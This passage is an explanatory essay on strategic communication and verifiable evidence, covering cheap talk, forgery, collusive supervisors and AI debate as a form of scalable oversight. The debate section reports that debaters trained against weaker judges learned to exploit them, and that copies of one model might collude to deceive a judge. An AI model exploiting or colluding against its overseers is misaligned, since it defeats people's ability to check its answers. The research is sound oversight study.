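| "Large" | 7 to 15 | 11 |

Head office grants the middle of each range because that is the average need of a manager who sends that message. A manager who needs 1.5 would like 2.25. Saying "small" gets her 1, and exaggerating by saying "medium" gets her 4.5. The grants are far enough apart that 1 is closer to what she wants, so she truthfully says "small".

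Those gaps also explain why the categories get wider. Call the manager's bias b, and consider a manager whose need, t, is on the border between a category of width x and the one above it, of width y. She must be indifferent between the two grants, t − x/2 and t + y/2, so her ideal budget, t + b, must lie halfway between them. The halfway point is t + (y − x)/4, so y = x + 4b. With b = 0.75, each category is 3 wider than the one below it, and the widths are 2, 5 and 8.

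A fourth category wouldn't fit. With N categories, the extra widths add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than the whole range of 15. The total is 9 for three categories and 18 for four. If the manager wanted $3.75 million (a quarter of the range) or more above her need, even two categories would be impossible, and head office would ignore her and always grant $7.5 million.

Head office learns a lot from three vague words. Its average squared error is 18.75 if it learns nothing and about 3.6 if she uses the three categories. There is always an equilibrium with no communication, like the one Milgrom ruled out for his salesman, and here there is also one with two categories, divided at a need of 6.

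Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this form, in which the sender in effect reports only which interval her type is in, under much more general assumptions. Under some further conditions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns her type. The receiver also does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

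The seller can't use rough categories the way the manager does. A manager with a small need doesn't want $11 million, but a seller with quality 1 wants the price paid for quality 5. If "good" fetched a higher price than "fair", every seller would say "good", whatever her quality, and the buyer would learn nothing from the word.

This argument depends on the seller having only one quality to report. Suppose she sells two products, A and B, each with a quality from 1 to 5, and cares only about the sum of their prices. If she truthfully says which is better and picks one at random when they tie, the buyer should pay 3.8 for the better product and 2.2 for the other. The buyer learns something, and the seller neither gains nor loses by lying because the total is 6 whichever product she names. But because lying costs her no money, even a small commission on A would make her claim uninformative.

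Lying usually has a cost in practice, and a cost that grows with the size of the lie can restore much of the information. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds that senders almost always exaggerate, but that receivers can correct for the exaggeration until senders run out of higher claims to make. Suppose types run from 0 to 1, the sender wants the receiver to take an action 0.25 above her type, and a lie costs her 2.5 times the square of its size. According to Kartik's formulas, a sender of type 0.40 then claims to be about 0.50, and the receiver infers that she is 0.40. She bears the cost of a lie that doesn't fool him because, if she claimed to be 0.40, he would infer a lower type. Types above about 0.85 don't have enough room to exaggerate, so they all claim to be 1 and the receiver can't tell them apart. If lying cost nothing and the bias were the same,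 he would learn nothing from any sender. When the sender always wants to seem as high as possible, the equilibria Kartik studies approach full disclosure as lying becomes very costly, and no disclosure as its cost falls to zero.

### When some claims can be proved and others can't

*Partial verifiability* lies between fully provable claims and cheap talk. A document rules out some types but leaves the sender room to misrepresent the rest, as with the pass mark shared by qualities 3, 4 and 5. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Matteo Escudé finds a setting of this kind in which the receiver still learns everything the sender knows. The sender starts out knowing no more than the receiver and secretly decides what to find out.

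In his main example, an analyst advises a client on an investment that has a 25% chance of being good. The client buys nothing if he thinks the chance is below 40%, a small stake if it is between 40% and 80%, and a large stake if it is 80% or more. The analyst earns 0, 1 or 3 accordingly. She can do any research she likes for free, and the client sees neither her method nor her result. She can always stay silent, but she can show a certificate only if her research puts the chance at 50% or more.

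She might choose research that leads her to either 0% or 80%. Since the results must average 25%, she reaches 80% about 31% of the time. If the client took the certificate to mean 80%, he would buy a large stake whenever he saw it, and she would earn 0.94 on average. But she could secretly switch to laxer research that leads to either 0% or 50%. She would then have a certificate half the time and, if the client still took it to mean 80%, would earn 1.5 on average.

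The client can work this out, so he can't believe that the certificate means 80%, or anything else above 50%. At 50% the temptation disappears, because research that led to any lower figure wouldn't earn a certificate. In equilibrium the analyst's research leads to 0% or 50%, and she shows the certificate at 50% and stays silent at 0%. The client assumes the worst about each message and is right both times, and the analyst earns 0.5.

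The client learns everything the analyst discovered, but the analyst chose to discover little. Half of the investments with a certificate are bad. If she could obtain a second certificate at 90%, she would look for results of 0% or 90% instead. Her average earnings would rise to 0.83, and the client would know more.

Escudé proves that this holds in every equilibrium under the following main assumptions. There are only two states, such as good and bad. The sender never loses by making the receiver more optimistic, and she can choose any research at no cost. What she can show depends only on what she now believes, not on how she came to believe it. Finally, she can *prove news better than the prior*, which means that at least one message would leave her better off than if nobody learned anything, even if the receiver read it as skeptically as possible.

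This result differs from the collapse of the certificates because the sellers already know their quality. A seller with quality 1 cannot avoid having bad news and forges to hide it, whereas the analyst can avoid acquiring any finding that she would want to pass off as a better one. An earlier version of *Covert learning and disclosure* states that, under partial verifiability, full disclosure would typically fail if the sender were given information rather than acquiring it.

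The fourth assumption also fails when everyone can print every certificate. A fully skeptical reader can then assume the worst type after any message, so no message can prove that the type is better than average. The theorem's result then matches the seller example. There is an equilibrium in which the sender learns nothing and conveys nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for her. The theorem doesn't apply when f is between 0 and 1, because an honest seller and a forger with products of the same quality know the same thing about the product but can show different certificates, which the third assumption rules out.

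Secret research also changes what happens when a manager may have no evidence. In Dye's model, a manager with bad news could stay silent and pass for one who had no evidence. But if she can secretly learn whatever she wants for free, investors can't give her the benefit of the doubt. If they paid more than the minimum when she was silent, she would find out everything, show good news and stay silent about bad news. In Escudé's version, the receiver therefore assumes the worst when she is silent.

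Being able to prove more can even hurt the sender. Suppose the investment has a 50% chance of being good, a small stake pays the analyst 2 instead of 1, and she has no certificates. The client buys a small stake without hearing anything, and she earns 2. If she has a certificate for beliefs of 90% or more, the client no longer accepts "I don't know", because he suspects that she looked for proof and found bad news. She then has to research the investment, obtains the certificate 56% of the time, and earns 1.67 on average.

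The receiver does best when only certainty is provable and every weaker claim is cheap talk. In the original example, the analyst could then sell nothing without a certificate that the investment was definitely good, so she would find out for certain and the client would learn the truth. If she could also certify a 50% chance that it was good, she would have a reason to stop there. This is a strong argument for demanding conclusive proof where research costs little, but a weaker one where certainty is expensive or out of reach.

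### Denying a true record

Besides making bad types look good, forgery helps people whose misconduct is on record, even if they never forge anything themselves. As the public learns how easy it is to fake a recording, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss a real one as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend."

The size of the benefit depends on how common forgery is. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that an official took a bribe. Genuine recordings surface for half of guilty officials, and forgers fake a recording of a share g of all officials, guilty or innocent. When the judge sees a recording, the probability of guilt is

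(0.5 + 0.5g) / (0.5 + 1.5g)

A recording makes guilt 98% likely if g is 1%, 75% likely if g is 20%, and 60% likely if g is 50%. A judge who needs to be 90% sure will convict on the recording alone only if g is below about 6%. If g is higher, the judge will acquit a guilty official even when the recording is genuine.

His denial is cheap talk because guilty and innocent officials can both say "that's a fake", and both could have said it before anyone knew how to fake a recording. It adds nothing to the judge's calculation. The denial seems more persuasive now only because other people's forgeries have raised g. Rewarding accusers for producing incriminating evidence may raise g further.

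*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that AI tools are raising g by making convincing fakes cheap to produce. In one of its cases, which Hong Kong police described in early 2024, an employee authorized large transfers after joining what appeared to be a video meeting with senior colleagues. The fraudsters had assembled the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings. The employee had treated familiar faces and voices as hard evidence, which was more reasonable when few people could fake them.

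Ferrara expects people in such an environment to make one of two mistakes: believing convincing fakes, or believing nothing, including true evidence. In the seller example, the first mistake is paying 5 for every "5" certificate, and the second is paying 1 for every one. A buyer who knows that f is 0.1 can avoid both by paying 4.29. Someone watching a video online usually has no such figure, and a guilty person has a strong incentive to exaggerate how common fakes are.

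Ferrara also argues that the possibility of forgery increases the rewards of delay as well as denial, because establishing what happened takes more time and money. This incentive is real, but the argument doesn't measure how often denials succeed, and the incentive's effect depends on whether the accuser has other evidence, such as bank records or a witness. The discount also applies to evidence that would clear someone. An innocent official with a genuine recording of himself refusing the bribe will find it harder to convince the judge, because a guilty official could have forged the same recording.

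## A supervisor who can hide or invent evidence about a worker

So far, most senders have held evidence about themselves or their own products. Inside an organization, the sender often reports on someone else. Foremen and auditors do this, as do AI systems that check other AI agents' records. The sender may have no reason of her own to hide what she finds, but the person she reports on can pay her to hide it.

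Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modeled an organization in which a principal hires a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows something about his job that the principal doesn't, and the supervisor sometimes obtains proof of it. She can report the proof or claim to have seen nothing, but she can't invent proof.

### Paying for silence

Suppose a firm pays a mechanic for each machine he repairs. An easy repair costs him $100 in time and effort, and a hard one costs him $200. The two are equally common, and only he knows which is which. The firm needs every machine to work, so it pays $200 each time, and he makes a $100 profit on each easy repair.

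The firm then hires a supervisor. In 60% of easy repairs she gets a photograph proving that the fault was simple, and in all other cases she finds nothing. If she shows the photograph, the firm pays the mechanic only $100. Easy repairs with a photograph make up 30% of all repairs, so an honest supervisor would save the firm $30 per repair on average, before her own pay.

The mechanic loses $100 when the supervisor shows a photograph, so he will pay her up to $100 not to show it. If she earns nothing extra for reporting, any payment below $100 leaves both of them better off. The firm can't solve this by assuming the worst when she reports nothing, because the mechanic would refuse hard repairs if it paid him only $100 whenever she found nothing.

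The firm can instead promise the supervisor a reward for each photograph. If the reward is $100, the mechanic can no longer outbid the firm, and the supervisor reports what she finds, assuming she is honest when she has nothing to gain by lying. The firm now pays $200 in total whether or not she reports. If a report reduced the total, she and the mechanic could gain by hiding the photograph and sharing the difference.

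Tirole showed that the principal in his model loses nothing by ruling out bribes. Suppose the firm allowed bribes, and the mechanic and supervisor split the gain evenly. The firm would pay $200, of which the mechanic would keep $150 and the supervisor $50. It could instead promise them the same amounts for reporting the photograph, and it would learn the truth at no extra cost.

The supervisor can still save the firm money, because she expects to earn $30 per repair in rewards and will therefore accept lower fixed pay. If she would otherwise want $50 per repair, the firm can offer her $20 plus the rewards, as long as she doesn't mind the uncertainty. The reward can also be below $100 if a secret payment is worth less to her than what the mechanic gives up. If the mechanic can pay only in favors, and the supervisor values $100 worth of favors at only $70, a $70 reward is enough.

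The mechanic may also pay her not to search. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose searching costs her $10. If the repair is easy, the mechanic expects to lose $60 when she searches, since she finds proof 60% of the time. With a $100 reward, she expects to earn $50 from searching after her costs, so he can buy her off for anything between $50 and $60. The reward has to rise to about $117 to prevent that. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore such deals if searching is cheap and likely to produce information.

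### A reward for proof, real or fake

Now suppose the supervisor can fake a photograph at a cost of k, which includes both the work involved and the risk of punishment. Call the reward w, and let B be what hiding a genuine photograph is worth to the mechanic, here $100. She won't sell her silence if w is at least B, and she won't fake a photograph if w is at most k. One reward therefore prevents both only if

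B ≤ w ≤ k

If k is below B, no reward can do it. The table shows what happens when B is $100.

| Reward, w | Faking costs $150 | Faking costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | She sells her silence | She sells her silence |
| $70 | She sells her silence | She sells her silence and fakes proof |
| $100 | She is honest | She fakes proof |
| $130 | She is honest | She fakes proof |
| $160 | She fakes proof | She fakes proof |

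When faking a photograph costs $40, a $100 reward earns the supervisor $60 on each fake. The firm would then receive a photograph for every repair, hard or easy, so it would learn nothing from them. To stop her from faking, it would have to cut the reward to $40, which the mechanic could easily outbid. A $70 reward causes both problems, because she still takes the mechanic's money to withhold a genuine photograph and still profits from faking one when she has none.

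She can also make money by threatening to submit fake proof. *Framing* means reporting invented evidence against an innocent person, and *extortion* here means demanding money not to do so. Suppose the mechanic has just finished a hard repair. If she shows a fake photograph, he gets $100 for work that cost him $200. If her reward is $100, framing him would earn her $60. He would pay up to $100 to avoid being framed, so they might settle on $80.

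Her threat is credible only when w is above k. If faking cost her $150, she would lose $50 by carrying out the threat, and a mechanic who knew that would refuse to pay. If the reward exceeded k by more than $100, she would frame him without asking for money, because he couldn't offer her enough.

The inequality depends on several simplifications. The supervisor cares only about money, loses nothing by hiding a photograph, and can make a secret deal with the mechanic that both will keep. Each knows what the other stands to gain. The firm can't tell a fake photograph from a genuine one, and the reward is its only tool. If secret payments lose value in the transfer, the lower limit falls below B. If the supervisor dislikes framing people, k rises.

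The firm could also lower B. If a photograph cut the mechanic's pay only to $160, hiding it would be worth $40 to him, and a $40 reward would keep the supervisor honest even when faking costs $40. But the firm would then recover only $40 of each $100 it overpays.

### When the state can't stop everything

In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) derived a similar inequality for police officers and inspectors. An officer who catches an offender can report him for a reward or take a bribe. She can also frame innocent people or extort money from them. The state can hire investigators, who are assumed to be honest, to look for bribery and framing.

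Let f be the fine for the original offense. Investigators discover a bribe with probability q, and the officer and the offender then each pay a fine F. Their expected fines reduce what they can gain from a bribe, so bribery stops when the reward reaches

r_B = f − 2qF

If investigators discover framing with probability s, and the officer then loses her reward and pays F, framing is profitable only when the reward is above

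r_F = sF / (1 − s)

These limits replace B and k. A reward prevents all corruption only if it is at least r_B and at most r_F.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should never set r_F above r_B, because if it did, it could save money on investigators by looking for framing less often and still deter it. The two limits may be equal when detection is cheap, but otherwise r_F is lower and some corruption remains. The best reward then equals one of the two limits, because any reward between them allows both bribery and extortion.

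Which limit is better depends on the circumstances, as two of their numerical examples show. All fines are $10,000 in both.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's share of the gain from a bribe | 70% | 30% |
| Innocent person's risk of being open to framing, relative to an offender's risk of detection | 30% | 10% |
| Highest reward that deters framing, r_F | $638 | $204 |
| Lowest reward that deters bribery, r_B | $8,000 | $9,600 |
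| Best reward | $638 | $9,600 |
| Corruption that remains | Bribes of $7,546 | Extortion payments of $9,386 |

In the first example, the state tolerates bribery because a bribe of $7,546 still punishes the offender. In the second, officers have less bargaining power, so bribes would be smaller and deter fewer offenses. Officers also have fewer chances to threaten innocent people, so the state does better to stop bribery and tolerate some extortion.

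Extortion weakens deterrence because it makes innocent people expect to pay too, which narrows the difference between the expected cost of breaking the law and that of obeying it. If an offender expects to pay $1,000 and an innocent person expects to pay $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it. In the first example, fines and rewards raise this difference from $539 to $935, compared with $1,100 without corruption.

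Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that the state should punish framing as heavily as possible but should not punish extortion. The repair example shows why. When the reward is $100 and faking costs $40, the mechanic pays the supervisor $80 to avoid losing $100. If the firm made extortion unprofitable but left framing profitable, the supervisor would submit the fake photograph, and the mechanic would lose the full $100.

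This argument assumes that she would carry out her threat and that her victim knows it. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that punishing extortion could help if some officers are bluffing, or if officers have to work to create situations in which they can frame people. Both conditions seem common enough that the conclusion is weak as advice and better read as a warning that stopping the demand for money doesn't remove the false evidence behind it.

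They also caution that an officer who earns money for each report may neglect work that brings no reward, such as passing information to a colleague. The state can instead pay higher wages, which give officers more to lose if investigators catch them, though this costs taxpayers money.

### Tolerating bribery but not extortion

An organization may have no honest outsiders to investigate its supervisors. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, studied this case with a different assumption about forgery. Their supervisor can hide evidence by herself but can forge it only with the worker's help. A police officer and a drunk driver, for example, can easily swap a blood sample if they cooperate. In the earlier inequality, k is infinite when the supervisor tries to forge evidence alone and zero when the worker helps.

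In this model, bribery means that the worker pays the supervisor to forge a report in his favor. Extortion means that the supervisor threatens to withhold genuine evidence that the worker did his job.

Suppose a salesman who works makes a sale half the time, while one who shirks never does. The firm rewards sales separately, and when he makes no sale, it sends a supervisor to find out whether he worked. She learns the truth 60% of the time and otherwise finds nothing. The firm would like to pay him a $100 bonus only if she proves that he worked.

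If she finds nothing, she and the worker can forge that proof and share the $100. The firm could prevent this by paying her $100 for reporting that she found nothing. But then, if she had genuine proof of his work, she would earn $100 by hiding it and nothing by showing it. If the firm also paid her $100 for showing proof, forgery would be profitable again.

The firm can stop both kinds of corruption only by paying the salesman's bonus when the supervisor finds nothing as well as when she proves that he worked. He then loses it only if she proves that he shirked. The firm can safely reward her for that proof, because she can't forge it alone and he won't help her. But this contract gives him little reason to work. If he works hard, he fails half the time and then always gets the bonus, which is worth $50 to him on average. If he shirks, he always fails but still gets the bonus 40% of the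 time, which is worth $40 on average.

Now suppose the firm requires proof of work for the bonus, pays the supervisor nothing for reporting either proof of work or a lack of evidence, and lets the supervisor and worker forge evidence together. When they forge it, they split the bonus evenly.

| Contract | Average bonus kept if he works | Average bonus kept if he shirks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
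| No corruption | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| Bribery tolerated | $40 | $20 | $20 |

The firm still spends $100 after each failure by a hard-working salesman, but he now has twice as much reason to work. The bribe costs him $50 whenever the evidence is missing, which happens more often if he shirks, because he fails more often. The firm couldn't impose that penalty itself without paying the supervisor to hide good evidence. If the salesman had all the bargaining power, he would keep the whole bonus and this advantage would disappear.

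Khalil and colleagues prove that a principal in their model should never tolerate extortion, because it takes money from workers who have done the right thing and so weakens their incentive to do it. The published version, *Bribery versus extortion* (2010), keeps both conclusions. Polinsky and Shavell sometimes prefer extortion because the state in their model can deter corruption with honest investigators and fines, and because it may rarely be possible to frame innocent people.

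For most principals who can't stop both, the case for tolerating bribery first is stronger. But this ranking is based only on incentives. In the example, 40% of the proofs the firm receives after a hard-working salesman's failure are forgeries. They happen to support a true conclusion, since he did work, but the firm couldn't safely use them for anything else, such as finding out why customers refused to buy. A principal who needs reliable records should be less willing to tolerate bribery than either model implies.

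Technology can ease the conflict by making evidence harder to forge. Khalil and colleagues mention cameras in patrol cars and at traffic lights, and cite research on trucking companies that could offer drivers better contracts after installing on-board computers. In the repair example, a tamper-proof camera would raise k and let the firm pay a reward large enough to beat any bribe. The firm would still need that reward if the supervisor could delete the footage.

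### When a supervisor's word is enough

Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, showed that a principal can benefit from hiring a supervisor who is free to report anything, true or false, even when the principal, supervisor and worker can all collude. According to Jing-Yuan Chiou, the principal in Baliga's model of a firm buying goods or services does as well with this soft information as with hard evidence.

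The repair example shows how this can happen. Suppose the supervisor always learns whether a repair is easy but has no photographs. She reports before the mechanic starts. If she says "easy", the firm offers him $100, and it pays her a $100 reward only if he does the work. If she says "hard", it offers him $200 and pays her nothing.

If she calls a hard repair easy, he will refuse, because the work would cost him $200. She could persuade him to accept only by paying him the missing $100, which is her entire reward, so she gains nothing by lying. B and k are both $100, so a reward of exactly $100 keeps her honest. The mechanic's decision to accept the job provides evidence that her word alone does not.

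The timing is essential because if she reported after he had finished, he would already have done $200 worth of work, and she could frame him without losing anything. Khalil and colleagues point to the same feature in Baliga's model, where a worker who faces extortion can quit. Many workers can't quit so easily, and an employee whose supervisor lies about last year's work can't take that work back.

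Cont, in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, finds that soft information is as good as hard evidence only if the supervisor sees either the truth or nothing. If her information can be wrong, the principal does better with evidence that she can't forge. Chiou examines whether Baliga's result survives other changes to the model, and finds that a supervisor's concern for her career can make collusion worse. The principal may then choose not to tell the supervisor's future employers everything about her performance.

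Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, found another reason soft information can be useful. In their model, the worker knows his own productivity and the supervisor has only a signal of it, so they have to negotiate any secret deal without knowing everything about each other.

Even a supervisor with hard evidence can find such bargaining difficult. Suppose hiding a photograph is worth $100 to half of all mechanics and $40 to the rest, and the supervisor's reward for reporting it is $30. If she knew how much each mechanic would pay, she would sell her silence to all of them. If she doesn't know, she can ask everyone for $40, or ask for $100 and report those who refuse. She chooses to ask for $100 because it earns her $65 on average. The firm then receives half of the photographs, whereas the same reward would have produced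 none if she had known what each mechanic would pay.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, connects this result to Tirole's model. The best contract with soft information matches one with hard evidence in which secret payments lose some of their value. Simpler models assume this loss, but in their model it results from the information and preferences of the people making the deal.

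That result holds only if the supervisor dislikes risk. If she didn't, the firm could pay her a fixed amount for each repair and let her hire the mechanic and keep whatever was left. She would have no reason to misreport, because any overpayment to the mechanic would reduce her own income. But that income would depend on how many repairs were hard, and a cautious supervisor would want the firm to share that risk. The more of it the firm takes on, the less she loses by calling an easy repair hard.

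## Debaters who can quote only the real text

A receiver who can't make one sender honest can bring in a second sender who wants the opposite decision. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI this way. In their scheme, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner.

In some debate experiments, the debaters can read a story that the judge can't. The debaters may argue whatever they like, but software marks every quotation that matches the text. A marked quotation is hard evidence that the story contains those words, while the arguments are soft information. Debaters can therefore withhold passages but can't forge a marked quotation.

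### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts asked in 1986 when competition between senders can protect a receiver who isn't skeptical. Suppose the client judges his new house only by the certificates he sees and never wonders about missing ones. If the contractor shows him seven passes, he thinks the house is perfect. But if a rival builder has copies of all ten certificates and wants the repair work, she will show him the three failures, so he sees the full record without having to suspect anyone.

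This works if, whenever the receiver is about to reach a wrong conclusion, at least one sender prefers the right one and can prove it. If the rival were the contractor's business partner, or had no record of the failures, the client would still be fooled.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders for whom one side's gain is the other's loss. The senders choose what research to commission and can't hide the results. Each can always reveal everything, so neither will accept less than she would get from full disclosure. Neither can get more than that, because the other would then get less. If some remaining doubt favored one sender, the other would remove it. Full revelation is the usual outcome, but it can fail when the senders have only a very limited choice of research.

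A rival can also change what the first sender shows. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, model two senders who each may or may not have evidence. If neither showing nor hiding evidence costs anything, each sender discloses what she would have disclosed alone. A second sender makes the first disclose more if hiding is costly, for example because of possible fines, and less if showing is costly.

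The last effect can hurt the receiver. Suppose the manager who must pay to disclose her firm's value has a firm equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. If disclosure costs 0.1, she hides values below 0.2. If an analyst also has a 50% chance of publishing the true value, whether or not the manager discloses it, she hides values below 0.4, because she may get the benefit of disclosure without paying for it. Investors still fail to learn the value of 20% of firms, but those values now range up to 0.4 instead of 0.2, so investors' average squared error is four times as large. Kartik and colleagues find that adding a second sender can do similar harm, even if that sender wants to push the receiver the other way.

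### Two debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. They used science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 in marked quotations. The judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop.

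They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The advocate got twice as much space per turn, so the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate. The advocate could also use marked quotations. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person who questions one AI model and decides whether to accept its answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

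Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories but had AI models do all the arguing. Their software required quotations to match the story exactly, except for capitals and punctuation. They told judges to trust only the marked quotations.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with one advocate | Accuracy with debate |
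|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 54% | 76% |

The difference in the first row is barely statistically significant. Michael and colleagues also started the single-advocate sessions months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people, though the result held when they adjusted for who was judging.

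The AI debaters in the second row used evidence badly, and about a third of the text they quoted repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues used a stronger model and, for each turn, chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Their judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with a single advocate. Human judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time, and AI judges who saw none were right 48% of the time.

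Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single advocate was more persuasive. A skilled advocate for a wrong answer has no equally skilled opponent to rebut the argument, as a debater would.

### How a true quotation can mislead

A story of 27,700 characters contains about 110 separate excerpts of 250 characters. A debater who shows one or two of them has many to choose from, like the sender who drew 50 balls in the urn experiment. The mark confirms that the quoted words are in the story, but the debater may have chosen the few sentences that suggest the wrong answer.

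Quoting only part of a sentence can also reverse its meaning. If a story reads "Nobody believed that the captain had betrayed them," a debater can quote "the captain had betrayed them" and have it marked as verified. Khan and colleagues' software ignored punctuation, so it would also accept a question that a debater had turned into a statement.

A transcript that Michael and colleagues chose as an illustration shows how a rival debater can correct a misleading quotation. The question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans. One debater defended the wrong answer, that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, by quoting him: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the first round, the judge gave that answer a 70% probability.

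The opponent argued that Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats, and quoted a passage where he plants an invoice in a stolen car after taking it from them. The judge had meanwhile asked the first debater for more of the original scene, and the longer quotation included a sentence where Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer. When a single advocate defended the wrong answer to the same question, the judge got it wrong.

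A judge who hears only one advocate can ask for contrary passages, but if the advocate produces none, the judge can't tell whether the advocate is hiding them or has none to show. The same uncertainty protected Dye's manager. Judges' failure to get the key evidence from a dishonest advocate contributed to 52% of the wrong single-advocate judgments in Michael and colleagues' experiment and 74% in Khan and colleagues'.

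The absence of contrary evidence is more informative when the advocate has a rival. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on an answer, and the advocate can find a genuine quotation to support it whether or not it is right. If the answer is wrong, the story may also contain a passage that disproves it. The table shows how confident the judge should be in the answer if the rival produces no such passage.

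| Chance that the story disproves a wrong answer | Chance that the rival shows the passage if it exists | Probability that the answer is right if the rival shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 78% |
| 80% | 50% | 63% |
| 20% | 90% | 55% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% |

The second row describes a less skilled rival. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, poorly chosen quotations from the debater with the correct answer contributed to 67% of the wrong judgments in debates. In the last row, the rival doesn't help because she doesn't want to show the passage either.

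### Passages that neither side wants to quote

Suppose two companies are competing to sell a hospital a pump, and both pumps have the same defect. Each company will point out faults that only the other's pump has, but neither will mention the defect they share. A debate between two wrong answers has the same weakness, because quoting a passage that disproves both answers would hurt both debaters.

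The experiments mostly avoided this by including a correct answer in every pair. But Michael and colleagues found that in 13% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the question rested on a false assumption or the supposedly correct answer was plainly wrong.

The scoring rule can also give opponents a common interest in keeping the judge unsure. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer. If the judge ends up 99% sure of one side, the winner scores about −0.01 and the loser −6.64, an average of −3.33. If the judge stays at 50%, both score −1. Two debaters who regularly swapped sides could therefore raise their average scores by agreeing to hide decisive passages.

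There is no sign that the students did this. They didn't know for certain whom they were debating, and they competed on separate leaderboards for correct and incorrect answers. A score that counted only wins and losses would remove this temptation, because the average would be the same whatever the judge decided.

It would not remove every reason for the debaters to cooperate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) cautions that advanced AI debaters might work together to deceive the judge. This is a particular concern when both are copies of the same model, as in Khan and colleagues' main experiments, because the copies may share aims beyond winning the debate.

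### When the text doesn't settle the question

Sometimes neither debater has a decisive passage. In another of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had to decide what the title of the story *Jupiter's Joke* meant. The debater defending the wrong answer admitted having no direct evidence. The debater defending the correct answer misread the story and said some emeralds were on Jupiter. The opponent then quoted a line showing they were on Mars. The location of the emeralds didn't explain the title, but the mistake damaged the credibility of the debater who made it, and the judge chose the wrong answer.

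Checking can even help the wrong side. In a debate about a story called *Stalemate in Space*, the debater with the correct answer lied about the plot. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge finished 99% sure of the wrong answer. A lie is a reason to distrust a debater, but it may be weak evidence that their answer is wrong. Under Irving and colleagues' original scheme, a debater caught lying would have lost automatically, so that debaters would learn never to lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because their debaters made honest mistakes.

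Some correct answers also depend more on the whole story than on any one sentence. Khan and colleagues judged that in 26% of the debates that went wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A judge who gives weight only to marked quotations will tend to underrate such answers.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can produce the right verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys to the judge. For example, a judge may correctly decide why Pashkov sold the weapons but come away with a false idea of who won in the end, which neither debater would have had a reason to correct.

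### Debates without a hidden text

The large gains in these experiments depended partly on the judge not knowing the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without a text that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate whose answer was wrong half the time. But without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they gave a weaker AI judge stronger debaters but no hidden text.

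More recent work shows that people can benefit from debate even without one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They had about half of the judges start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while with a single advocate it barely changed, from 51% to 49%.

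Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setup, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. These judges often knew the answer already, so debate had less room to help them and more room to mislead them.

This experiment weakens the view that debate works only with checkable quotations, but people were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate. The difference between their 58% accuracy and the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment can't be attributed to quotation checking, because the questions, debaters and judges' starting beliefs also differed.

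Other recent work uses debate to train AI models, which gives debaters a stronger incentive to find a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that a weaker judge can reward a stronger model more accurately after hearing a debate. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

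### What quotation checking does by itself

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues marked quotations both in debates and when a single advocate argued alone. Comparing debate with a single advocate in their experiments therefore measures the effect of adding a rival, but not the effect of checking quotations.

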